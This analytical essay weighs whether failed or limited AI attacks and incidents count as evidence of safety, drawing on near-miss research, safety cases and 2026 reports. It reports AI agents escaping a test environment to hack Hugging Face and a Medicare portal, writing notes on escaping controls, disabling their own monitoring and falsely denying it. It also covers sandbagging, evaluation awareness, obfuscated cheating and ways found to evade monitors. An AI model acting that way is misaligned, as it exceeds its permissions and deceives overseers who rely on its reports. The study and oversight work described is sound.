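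Trained researchers may also warrant more concern than novices. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* reports that Anthropic's 2026 misuse report included five cases in which researchers used its AI for biological research that could have aided weapons development. Anthropic banned accounts, but Volz's *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* explains that the company could not tell whether the work was legitimate, because research towards a vaccine can look much like research towards a weapon. It is therefore not known whether these cases were failed attempts at misuse. The researchers had training that the novices in the trial lacked, and the trial did not measure how much AI helps people with such training.

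Developers have acted before the evidence was conclusive. In July 2025 OpenAI began treating its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology as a precaution, though it acknowledged having no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for known kinds of weapon and a higher one for novel weapons. In September 2026 it treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold, and in November it judged that the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher one.

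The judgement about the lower threshold is consistent with the trial, because it concerns a model released a year later and a developer may reasonably add safeguards when it cannot rule out a serious danger. The judgement about the higher threshold relies on tests of a system that is still improving. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, agreed with this judgement in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

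## Whether failed attempts make people more careful

A failed attack gives its potential victims a chance to prepare for the next one. The US Navy had no such chance after al-Qaeda's boat was stranded in Aden, because nobody in the United States heard about it until it was too late. But even people who know about a failed attack may take it as a sign that they were safe all along.

### "It held" and "it almost happened"

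A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, often by luck. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley of Georgetown University have studied for years how people react to near misses. In one experiment, they asked students, NASA employees and contractors to rate a fictional manager in charge of an unmanned spacecraft. The manager had made several poor decisions, such as not investigating a possible design flaw because time was short. Some read that the mission succeeded. Others read that the flaw caused trouble after launch, but the spacecraft survived because of where the sun happened to be. The rest read that the sun was in the wrong place and the spacecraft failed.

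In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked participants to rate a manager who made the same decisions in every version of a scenario. Participants rated the manager about as highly when luck prevented a failure as when the project succeeded, and significantly lower when it failed.

In another experiment by Dillon and Tinsley, participants operated a simulated Mars rover and decided each day whether to drive. They learned that a severe storm was 95% likely and that such a storm had a 40% chance of wrecking the wheels, so driving carried a risk of about 38%. One group also read that the rover had come through earlier storms undamaged, but the briefings were otherwise identical. *How to Avoid Catastrophe* (2011), which they wrote with Peter Madsen for Harvard Business Review, reports that three-quarters of the group told about the earlier storms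 chose to drive, compared with 13% of the others.

Surviving earlier storms can be evidence that the wheels are sturdy. Suppose someone thinks the chance of wheel failure in a storm is equally likely to be 10% or 40%, which averages 25%. After three storms without a failure, Bayes' rule lowers that average to about 17%. But the participants did not seem to reason this way. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that participants felt safer without necessarily thinking that failure had become less likely. *Construal level theory and risky decision making following near‐miss events* (Kirshner, 2021) links the riskier choices to neglect of the base rate.

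Expertise doesn't seem to protect people much from becoming less careful after a near miss. Newswise summarises a 2011 study in which Dillon, Tinsley and Matthew Cronin tested professional risk experts as well as the general public. In both groups, people who had experienced a near miss bought less flood insurance than others, and some bought none. They were also less willing to evacuate before a hurricane.

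Whether a near miss makes people more careful can depend on how they interpret it. Suppose a storm drops a tree on a neighbour's empty car. One resident may think that nobody was hurt, and another that somebody could have been in the car. Dillon, in *Close encounters*, calls the first reading a resilient near miss and the second a vulnerable one. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and more precautions when they saw it as one that almost happened. The pattern appeared in decisions about evacuating a home, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water.

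Knowing about a harmless near miss can make people less careful than knowing about none. In *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (2015), Dillon and Tinsley compared people who knew of a past near miss that did no damage, people who knew of one with obvious bad consequences, and people who knew of none. Those who knew of the harmless one took the fewest precautions. They were also more optimistic in general, which explained part of the difference.

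Most of these experiments used invented situations, and the evidence from real ones is more mixed. In *Factors of influence on flood risk perceptions related to Hurricane Dorian*, De Wolf, Robinson and colleagues surveyed 871 Florida residents in 2019 as the hurricane approached, and 255 of them again months after it had missed the state. Respondents worried less about flooding the second time. But people would probably worry less after any storm had passed, and the survey had no comparison group that the hurricane hit.

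*Risk perceptions and mitigation behaviors of residents following a near-miss wildfire* found that residents felt less at risk after a fire had narrowly missed them, yet planned to take more precautions than before. An article from AIHA, an American association for workplace health and safety, says the research is "unequivocal" that people usually find near misses reassuring. The wildfire study is consistent with this, but it suggests that people who feel reassured sometimes still intend to be more careful.

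### How small departures become normal

Organisations can repeat a near miss so often that they stop noticing it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven.

Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the shuttle's booster rockets. The engineers had expected the rubber seals in these joints, called O-rings, to suffer no damage in flight. On the second shuttle flight, in 1981, gas eroded one of them. The shuttle came home safely, so the engineers decided that a little erosion was acceptable. Later flights also damaged seals and returned safely, and each time the engineers accepted more damage as normal. In Vaughan's account, they mostly followed the rules and believed they were being careful. As Literary Hub explains the idea,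 a departure that people repeat without catastrophe becomes the organisation's norm.

The space shuttle flew safely 24 times before the Challenger disaster. By the rule of three, that record is compatible with a risk of up to about 12% per flight. This bound assumes that conditions stay the same, but Challenger's last launch took place in much colder weather than any earlier launch, and rubber seals a joint more slowly when it is cold.

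Ribbonfarm's *Should You Count Near-Misses as Successes or Failures?* (2012) quotes Dillon, who summed up the attitude when he told Wired, "It worked, so let's do it again."

### The man who wanted his deposit back

On 26 February 1993 a truck bomb exploded in the garage under the World Trade Center in New York. It killed six people and injured more than a thousand, but Ramzi Yousef, who led the attack, had hoped to topple one tower onto the other. Investigators traced a piece of the truck to a rental office in New Jersey. Mohammed Salameh had rented the truck, told the office it was stolen, and kept coming back for his $400 deposit. The FBI arrested him six days after the bombing.

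The 9/11 Commission, the official American inquiry into the attacks of 2001, found that the public remembered the stupid man with the deposit, even though prosecutors had presented evidence of Yousef's ingenuity. The Commission also concluded that the successful trials had made the courts and the police look well equipped to deal with terrorism. As a result, politicians and journalists were slow to ask whether convicting these bombers would protect the country from others like them.

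The trials did remove several dangerous people. But Salameh's stupidity revealed little about Yousef, who escaped abroad and spent the next two years planning further attacks. One was a plot with his uncle, Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, to blow up about a dozen airliners. Mohammed later proposed the attacks of 11 September 2001. According to the Commission, he said the 1993 bombing had taught him that explosives were troublesome and that he needed a new method. (The Commission relied on reports of his interrogations and could not question him itself.)

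The Port Authority of New York and New Jersey, which ran the towers, learned more from the 1993 bombing. It spent about $100 million on improvements, including better emergency lighting in the stairwells, and held regular fire drills. The 1993 evacuation took more than four hours, while in 2001 most people below the burning floors who could walk got out in under an hour. The Port Authority had seen tens of thousands of people struggle down dark, smoky stairs, which made it hard to conclude that the building had coped well.

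Hindsight makes the wider failure look more obvious than it was. In the mid-1990s officials had many possible threats to consider, and most never materialised. To know how much attention a failed attack deserved, we would have to count the failed attacks that weren't followed by anything worse, and hardly anyone writes about those. Tinsley points out that many man-made disasters followed near misses that organisations had ignored. But if there were 1,000 near misses and 10 disasters, each preceded by one near miss, only 1% of the near misses would have led to a disaster. Acting on a near miss can still be worthwhile if the disaster would be terrible and the precaution is cheap.

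### Would a series of attacks force a response?

A warning shot is a limited or failed harmful event that reveals a larger danger in time to act. titotal, whose simulation suggests that the first AI systems to attack would be badly prepared, expects such events to have a large effect. The attacks of September 2001, which killed about 3,000 people, changed airport security for decades, and the Chernobyl accident held back nuclear power for as long. People are already worried about AI, so titotal thinks an AI that deliberately killed someone would provoke a very strong reaction.

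titotal grants that a laughable first attack might make people relax. But if a slightly stronger attack followed, and then a stronger one again, titotal cannot see how people would fail to notice. Relaxing is more likely when there are only one or two plotters, which titotal thinks may be the case for people who want to use AI to take over the world.

History only partly supports this confidence. Al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in 1998, killing more than 200 people, and struck USS Cole in 2000. The US government fired missiles at al-Qaeda's camps after the embassy bombings and tried to capture its leader, but it responded on a much larger scale only after the September 11 attacks killed about 3,000 people in 2001. The earlier attacks drew the government's attention, but not enough to prevent the deadliest one.

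The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises a different problem in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). Warnings may get people's attention without giving them a solution. A government might agree that a type of AI is dangerous while nobody knows how to make it safe, and some developers might carry on anyway because the rewards are large. Carlsmith also expects more capable systems may give fewer warnings. A weak system that wants power might try to seize it clumsily, whereas a stronger one could realize that people would stop it, and so behave well until it was likely to succeed.

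titotal and Carlsmith could both be right, since one is mainly describing weak systems and the other strong ones. They differ on whether people would react strongly enough to the weak systems to prevent the strong ones from existing. titotal thinks a few serious attacks could lead to a ban on AI development or to much safer AI. For Carlsmith, the period of clumsy attacks could end before anyone has found a fix.

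Too many warnings may also be a problem. Martin Zugec of the security company Bitdefender complains in The Hacker News that reports of AI attacks often leave out important details, such as that an attack worked only with the target's defences switched off. Zugec fears that defenders tired by constant exaggeration may miss a real breakthrough. This is plausible, though Zugec offers no measurements, and Bitdefender sells the kind of existing defences the article recommends. Research on hurricanes is a little reassuring. Dillon cites a 1998 study of South Carolina residents who had evacuated for a storm that then struck elsewhere. The false alarm played only a minor part in their decisions about the next hurricane.

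### OpenAI's agents in 2026

In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped their test environment and got into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Law360's *OpenAI Says AI Agent Hacked Startup Platform During Testing* reports that OpenAI called this "an unprecedented cyber incident". The agents had gone beyond what their developer intended, whereas people had chosen the targets in the espionage campaign run with Claude.

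In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, most from May or June, Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

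The Medicare and Hugging Face break-ins succeeded, but they resemble near misses because agents with that kind of access could have done much more harm. Australia's prime minister said the direct effects of the Medicare breach were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". This is close to the interpretation of near misses that Tinsley and colleagues found makes people more careful.

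The delay in reporting the Medicare breach made it less useful as a warning. Hugging Face could not prepare for this danger in July, because even the Australian government would not hear about it for another two months.

### What people did, and what they promised

The most concrete change came at OpenAI. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) describes a three-week test by two researchers of the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid it, and also found that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the testing began. In *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), OpenAI says it now monitors every such run, and every evaluation, for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

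State officials and lawyers also acted fairly quickly. In August, 15 attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records, including notes that an agent had left itself about escaping its controls (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). A public interest law group sued in September, arguing that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI called the suit meritless (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). California brought its own suit in November, and OpenAI complained that the state was singling it out (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*).

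The law group also alleges that OpenAI already knew of hundreds of rogue agents running without proper safeguards, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. If a court finds this true, OpenAI's conduct would look much like that of the shuttle engineers in Vaughan's account, who grew used to damaged seals because the shuttle kept coming back.

National governments have mostly made promises. On 29 September several AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. Six companies, including OpenAI, agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Members of Congress have proposed three major bills on advanced AI, which Transformer compares in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), but none had become law by early December.

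| Who | Done by early December 2026 | Promised or undecided |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Published 19 cases and extended its monitoring | Outside auditors by 31 December |
| US states | 15 told OpenAI to keep its records, and California sued | What California wins, if anything |
| Courts | Received both suits over Hugging Face | Any order to prevent further hacking |
| US federal government | Signed a voluntary accord with companies | Minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and three bills |
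| Australia | Criticised OpenAI publicly | Tighter rules on AI |

These responses give titotal's argument some support. The incidents did little direct damage, yet within months OpenAI faced lawsuits and was watching its agents more closely. But nobody stopped the company from developing more capable agents, and it released its next flagship model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. It's also hard to say how much of the response the incidents caused. The METR researchers found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring by looking for them, and the White House accord covers much more than rogue agents.

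This was only a mild test of titotal's prediction, which was about AI that deliberately kills people. Carlsmith's worry that attention may not produce solutions has held up better so far. OpenAI has become better at catching misbehaving agents, but catching them doesn't explain why they misbehave.

### Intent, persistence or error

On 20 October OpenAI described two more cases, in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI thought this might be a "benign" kind of over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

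An agent might do such a thing because it misunderstands what its instructions allow. It might be over-persistent, pushing aside whatever gets in the way of the task it was given. Or it might have an aim of its own, such as avoiding oversight, that it would pursue even when this did not help with the task.

The public evidence does not show which explanation is right, and different incidents may have different causes. Notes on how to escape controls suggest more than a simple mistake, because they describe the controls as an obstacle, but an agent that only wanted to finish its work could also have written them. The false denial looks more like deliberate concealment, but language models also give false accounts of themselves for no apparent purpose, as Claudius the shopkeeper did when it claimed to be a human in a blazer.

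Developers can learn more by changing the conditions and running the agent again. If the agent made a mistake, telling it more clearly what is off limits should stop the behaviour. If it was too persistent, it should leave the controls alone when it can easily finish the task without touching them. If it interferes with its monitoring even then, it is more likely to have an aim of its own. Good behaviour is harder to interpret, since an agent that wanted to avoid oversight might also behave well if it recognised the experiment.

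Over-persistence is less sinister than a hidden aim, but that doesn't mean later systems will be less dangerous. A more capable agent with the same habit will get past more obstacles, including some that people put there for safety. Better understanding should reduce honest mistakes, as Shah and colleagues argued, but it does not by itself make an agent more willing to stop.

### Correcting only the misbehaviour that shows

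After an incident, a developer will train its agents not to repeat it. This can make the agents look safer than they are. Suppose agents misbehave in 100 of every 10,000 runs and the developer's monitors catch 60 of those cases. If training removes every kind of misbehaviour the monitors can catch and nothing else, the number of recorded cases falls from 60 to zero, but agents still misbehave in 40 runs.

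Training can also teach an agent to avoid detection. If half of the 60 visible cases stop and the other half become invisible, the recorded count again falls to zero, while the true number is 70. An observer who only counts incidents cannot distinguish the cases that stopped from those that became invisible.

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied a model that cheated on programming tasks. A second model monitored the reasoning it wrote before acting and often found explicit plans to cheat. When the researchers penalised such plans during training, the model still cheated at a high rate but stopped including plans to cheat in its written reasoning. This didn't require a long-term scheme, because training rewarded runs in which the monitor flagged nothing.

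Baker and colleagues therefore advised developers not to train directly against what a model writes in its reasoning, even though this means tolerating some visible bad plans. Developers can apply the same idea to other kinds of monitoring by keeping some checks out of training. If those checks also show less misbehaviour, the agents have probably improved, at least in the ways the checks can detect.

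## When an early failure is good evidence of safety

Japan's balloon bombs failed, and Americans could safely have concluded that more balloons would fail too. Al-Qaeda's first boat attack in Aden also failed, but the group salvaged the boat and hit a warship nine months later. Six questions help to tell such cases apart:

1. Is the cause of the failure known, and is it hard to remove?
2. Did the actor make a full and skilful effort?
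3. Does the actor survive the failure and find out what went wrong?
4. Can the actor get more resources or replacements?
5. Are defenders improving faster than attackers?
6. Could people undo the damage from a first success?

A failure predicts later failures only while its cause lasts. For example, al-Qaeda only had to load its boat less heavily, but Japan could not change the weather. Someone who finds one cause may miss others, as the US Navy did with its torpedoes. An AI system's lack of knowledge or skill is usually a temporary cause, because the next model may know more or be more skilled. The need for rare materials or months of laboratory work lasts longer.

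An early failure is better evidence of safety when the attempt was serious, because a casual attempt often fails where a serious one would succeed. How much effort is enough depends on which attackers we are worried about. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues write in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) that limited elicitation may be enough to judge what unsophisticated attackers could do with a model, but that judging what sophisticated attackers could do calls for a much more thorough attempt.

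To improve, an actor has to survive the failure and learn from it. Japan's army could have kept launching balloons, but it heard almost nothing about where they landed. Someone who misuses an AI agent usually risks little and gets a full record of what the agent did. An actor who learns nothing can still become more dangerous by trying more often or getting better equipment. For someone misusing AI, the better equipment is the next model, which somebody else pays to develop.

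Defenders can cancel out attackers' progress only if they improve at least as fast. Trebbi and colleagues give an attack's chance of success as *A* ÷ (*A* + *D*), where *A* is the attackers' capability and *D* is the defenders'. A 5% success rate therefore means that *D* is 19 times *A*. If *A* then doubles three times while *D* doubles twice, the success rate rises to 8 ÷ (8 + 76), or about 9.5%.

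People should demand more evidence of safety when they could not undo a system's first success at causing harm, even though this does not make that success any more likely. A shop owner can switch off an AI agent that gives away the stock, but nobody can recall a virus after its release. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) gives 0.1% as an example of an acceptable probability that a deployment of AI causes a catastrophe. By the rule of three, showing this from a track record alone would take about 3,000 deployments without a catastrophe. No developer has a record like that, so the case for safety has to include reasons why the system would fail to cause a catastrophe.

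One obstacle that nobody can remove may outweigh five worrying answers, so the answers don't add up to a score. They also apply only to one actor using one method. Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons never worked, but the cult still had the money and people to make sarin.

### The inability argument

When deciding whether to release a model, some developers prepare a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is unlikely to cause unacceptable harm in a particular setting. A safety case can include an inability argument, which is that the system is safe because it cannot cause the harm, whatever it or its user intends.

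Clymer and colleagues set out an early general version in March 2024. It makes the deliberately strong claim that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even if its developer removed all restrictions and published it for anyone to run.

To support the claim, a red team first lists ways that users, or the system itself, could cause a catastrophe. Trying most of these would be dangerous, so the team designs proxy tasks, which are safer tasks that any system able to carry out the real plan could also do. For example, if the plan is for the system to earn money and copy itself across the internet, one proxy task is to open an account on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, without help. If the system fails the proxy tasks despite the team's best efforts to make it succeed, the team concludes that it could not carry out the plan.

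Goemans and colleagues worked out the details for hacking. They start with the easiest routes to serious harm, since a system that can't manage those is unlikely to manage harder ones. In their main example, a person without technical skills uses a model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The proxy tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver must find a string of characters hidden in a target system. Evaluators also have to measure how well people do without AI, so they can tell whether a model with a given score would raise a beginner to the level of, say, a cybersecurity apprentice.

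It is easy to draw the wrong conclusion about real harm from a model's performance on a proxy task. Goemans and colleagues warn that commercial pressure may lead evaluators to choose tasks that the model does badly. A model that fails a test of the whole job may also still be dangerous to the public, because a person can do the parts it can't. For example, the hackers who used Claude for espionage checked its false findings themselves.

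### Drawing out what a model can do

A model's failure on a proxy task is good evidence of safety only if the evaluators tried hard to make it succeed. Clymer and colleagues recommend training the model further (fine-tuning it) on examples of people doing the task well. If it still fails, that is strong but not conclusive evidence that it lacks the ability. There may be too few examples, or the model may be able to do the task only by a method the examples don't show.

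For the most serious threats, Goemans and colleagues also want evaluators to give the model tools and keep improving their prompts until more work brings little benefit. A state might still get better results, for instance by training the model on a private collection of software flaws, so they suggest setting the danger threshold low enough to allow for this.

A model could also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues thought the models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of it. Developers can no longer dismiss the problem so easily. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that its models may recognize evaluations more often than the company believes.

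### Margins and expiry dates

Red teams can't think of everything, so Clymer and colleagues ask for a margin of safety, meaning evidence that a system is well short of the dangerous ability. Developers can look for this margin by testing the system on easier versions of the task. A model that can't do even the simplest steps of a cyberattack has a wider margin than one that fails only at the last step.

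The margin shrinks as models improve. Let *H* be the current time horizon, *H*\* the horizon at which a model would become dangerous, and *d* the time in which horizons double. The margin then lasts for

*d* × log<sub>2</sub>(*H*\* ÷ *H*)

Suppose, for illustration, that *H* is 5 hours and *H*\* is 40 hours, a gap of three doublings. That margin would last about 11 months at METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, or 21 months at the older estimate of seven. A new tool that doubles what the model can do would immediately use up one of the three doublings.

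Even 11 months may be an overestimate. The horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time, and an attacker who can easily retry doesn't need to succeed that often. On the simplest version of METR's curve, with *k* equal to 1, a model with a 5-hour horizon succeeds at 40-hour tasks about 11% of the time.

An inability argument therefore needs an expiry date. Clymer and colleagues tie each safety case to a deployment window and want a new assessment before the developer extends it. They also want checks during the window, since a model may learn from use and people may build better software around it. If a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), anyone can keep a copy, so the developer can't withdraw the model if the argument stops holding. The developer therefore has to look much further ahead before publishing them.

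In practice, safety assessments soon need review. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, judged the risk from the company's summer 2025 models to be "very low, but not fully negligible". According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that this also held for future models within a specified scope. By August 2026, the company had raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assesses agents inside four AI companies, covers only one month.

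Evaluators are also running out of tasks that models fail. The same blog post notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had saturated, meaning that models did too well on them for the tests to reveal a limit. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on the model's abilities, but could not establish one. METR still thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, because it had seen the model misread subtle instructions and choose poor measures of success, and because the results fitted the existing trend. This judgement is reasonable, but it is weaker evidence than a clear failure on an easy version of the task.

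### Safe because it is weak

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) gave METR's view of Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. The reviewers called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

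The review was fairly light and relied entirely on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut parts of it but did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions after the company's comments.

This is reassuring about the models of July 2026, but the reassurance doesn't carry over to stronger ones. To use invented figures, suppose a model has a 5% chance of being misaligned enough to attempt something catastrophic, and a 1% chance of succeeding if it does. The risk is 0.05%. If its successor is just as likely to try but has a 40% chance of succeeding, the risk is 2%, forty times as high. To keep the risk at 0.05%, the developer would have to make an attempt forty times less likely or find safeguards that stop nearly all attempts.

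Developers therefore need other arguments as models improve. Clymer and colleagues expect them to turn next to control arguments, in which safeguards prevent a capable system from doing harm, and then to trustworthiness arguments, in which the system would not do harm even if it could. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) likewise predicts that inability arguments will dominate early safety cases but not later ones. Anthropic already combines all three kinds of argument. It argues in its report that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities (roughly, the ability to do harmful work unnoticed), that serious undetected misalignment is unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit some of the harm. Jurkovic and colleagues were most reassured by what the models couldn't do, but that evidence will weaken as models improve.

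METR reached a similar conclusion about AI that automates AI research. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report had not adequately supported its rating of "very low" for this risk. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

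The formula for the margin assumes steady progress, which may not hold. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even over months, because nobody knows whether self-improving AI will suddenly produce far more powerful systems. Anthropic also lists a sudden change in capabilities among the limitations of its analysis. If such a change happened, a reassessment scheduled from past trends would come too late.

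### The case for reassurance

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the strongest case for reassurance in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Their case doesn't depend on AI staying weak. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control and that its effects will arrive over decades. They don't mean that AI is unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

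They distinguish the invention of better methods from the slower work of turning those methods into products and getting people to use them. Organisations then have to change how they work, which takes longest. Factory owners, for example, gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their buildings around them, decades after the motors became available. Narayanan's slides on the essay describe a big gap between models and products, and note that tests of a model don't show whether a product based on it is useful.

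Slow adoption gives people time to learn from mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that a system will have to work well on minor tasks before anyone trusts it with important decisions. If it takes instructions too literally or lacks common sense, it will fail when little is at stake. The driverless car industry has worked somewhat like this. After a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023, California suspended the company's permits, and General Motors, which owned Cruise, later stopped funding its robotaxis.

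For deliberate harm, they rely more on defences outside the model. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the user will send it to customers or to victims of fraud, but an email provider can filter out the fraud. They recommend preparing society to withstand and recover from many kinds of harm, which they call resilience, over trying to keep powerful models in a few hands.

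None of this follows from the failure of a particular model, because a poor model is little evidence about how quickly hospitals and courts will adopt a good one. Many people became interested in the essay after GPT-5 disappointed them in August 2025. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor called this strange and suggested that such readers might not quite understand the thesis.

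The essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that AI's effects may well be gradual at first, but that this doesn't make AI continuous with past technologies. It concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035, but disagrees with them about whether AI could change human life more than any earlier technology. A slow start is compatible with both views, so it can't settle the dispute.

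A more practical objection is that criminals can use AI without regulators' approval or a redesigned factory. Within a year of the espionage campaign, Anthropic found the same methods among every class of attacker it investigated. Attackers also learn from their failures, and a system that hides its aims could do well in minor work. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore more convincing for mistakes than for misuse or deceptive misalignment. The record so far still gives them some support on misuse, since the largest theft of 2026 relied mostly on old methods.

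### If the defenders are incompetent

Resilience depends on defenders doing their jobs reasonably well, and Ihor Kendiukhov expects many of them not to. In *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* (March 2026), he argues that fairly ordinary AI systems could defeat humanity because of its own incompetence. These systems would be slightly better than people in the relevant fields but unable to improve themselves rapidly, and a competent civilisation would catch and contain them.

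In Kendiukhov's scenarios, a government orders a company to switch off its safety filters because they slow industry, or companies reject a safety technique because it raises costs by 2%. Some people openly help a hostile AI, out of excitement or for money. Warnings appear in public, but nobody with the power to act on them does so.

Kendiukhov supports this with incidents from AI companies. At OpenAI, a bug reversed a model's training signal. Human raters had given very low marks to sexually explicit text, so the bug pushed the model to produce as much of it as possible. The team was asleep and noticed only when the training run had finished. At Meta, a director of alignment connected an agent to a real email account and had to run to a computer to stop it deleting messages.

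These stories are good evidence that experts can be careless. They are much weaker evidence that society would let an AI system kill large numbers of people, because the damage was small and Kendiukhov picked the incidents for their absurdity. People often take more care when the stakes are obvious, though NASA's shuttle engineers knew the stakes and still got used to damaged seals.

One commenter objected to the post, arguing that a disaster that kills everyone is much less likely without rapid self-improvement, and that general incompetence would also hinder AI development. If bots were good at hacking but poor at writing secure code, they might fill the internet with scams and broken software until chip factories and research laboratories stopped working. That would be terrible, but it would stop AI from becoming more powerful. Another commenter hoped that a near miss with severe damage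 would make organisations more careful. A third pointed out that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the people behind the scenario *AI 2027*, doesn't consider the American government in it competent. Someone replied that such scenarios do assume incompetence, but not enough of it.

Even if Kendiukhov's scenarios seem far-fetched, they show that an inability argument has to use a danger threshold that reflects the defences people actually have. In the earlier illustration, the dangerous horizon was 40 hours. If an attack that takes a skilled person 20 hours would succeed against a badly run hospital, that hospital's margin is 3.6 months shorter at the latest doubling time.

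### Three cases

The table applies the six questions to three cases. For driverless cars, the harm in question is a serious crash, which nobody intends.

| Question | Espionage campaign with Claude | Novice biology trial | Driverless cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the cause known and hard to remove? | Partly known, but better models could remove much of it | Not established, though lack of laboratory practice is likely and slow to remove | Usually known after an incident, but rare situations take years to fix |
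| Was it a full and skilful effort? | Largely, for 2025 | No, because the users were novices | Yes |
| Does the actor survive and get feedback? | Probably, since Anthropic banned accounts but the hackers could see what worked | A real novice could try again, but results would come slowly | Yes, from tests, incidents and recalls |
| Are resources and replacements available? | Yes, with state backing and newer models | Newer models are, but materials may not be | Yes, for companies that can afford years of losses |
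| Are defenders improving faster? | Some are, and others are slow to install fixes | Unknown | No opponent is trying to defeat the cars |
| Could people undo a first success? | They can block access but not recover secrets | Possibly not | Not a death, but the company can ground its cars |

The limited success of the espionage campaign is poor evidence of safety. Claude's false findings were a real obstacle, but the hackers had resources, feedback and the prospect of better models. They also broke into some of their targets, so the campaign was only partly a failure.

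The biology trial is better evidence, though only against a dramatic benefit to novices from mid-2025 models. The finding may remain true of those models, but newer ones have probably made it outdated as a guide to current risk. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an October 2026 statement in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the company had "seen concerning results in bio uplift trials". (Uplift trials measure how much AI helps people to do something.) The statement gives no figures, so those results are hard to compare with the published trial. Because a biological attack could be impossible to reverse, people should want stronger evidence here than they would for a shopkeeping agent.

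Early driverless cars were a poor guide to how well later ones would drive, but the feared disasters didn't happen either. Companies wanted to prevent crashes, each crash did limited damage, and nobody was redesigning the streets to trick the cars. Cases like this are the best support for Narayanan and Kapoor's view, but they don't apply well when an attacker wants to cause harm.

### Judgement and hindsight

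Two careful people could fill in that table differently, because "hard to remove" has no agreed meaning and somebody has to decide which proxy tasks represent a real attack and how wide a margin is enough. Access to secret information doesn't remove the difficulty. METR reports that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted from its November assessment had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to interpret it. Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that outsiders can check these judgements instead of having to trust the evaluator's conclusion.

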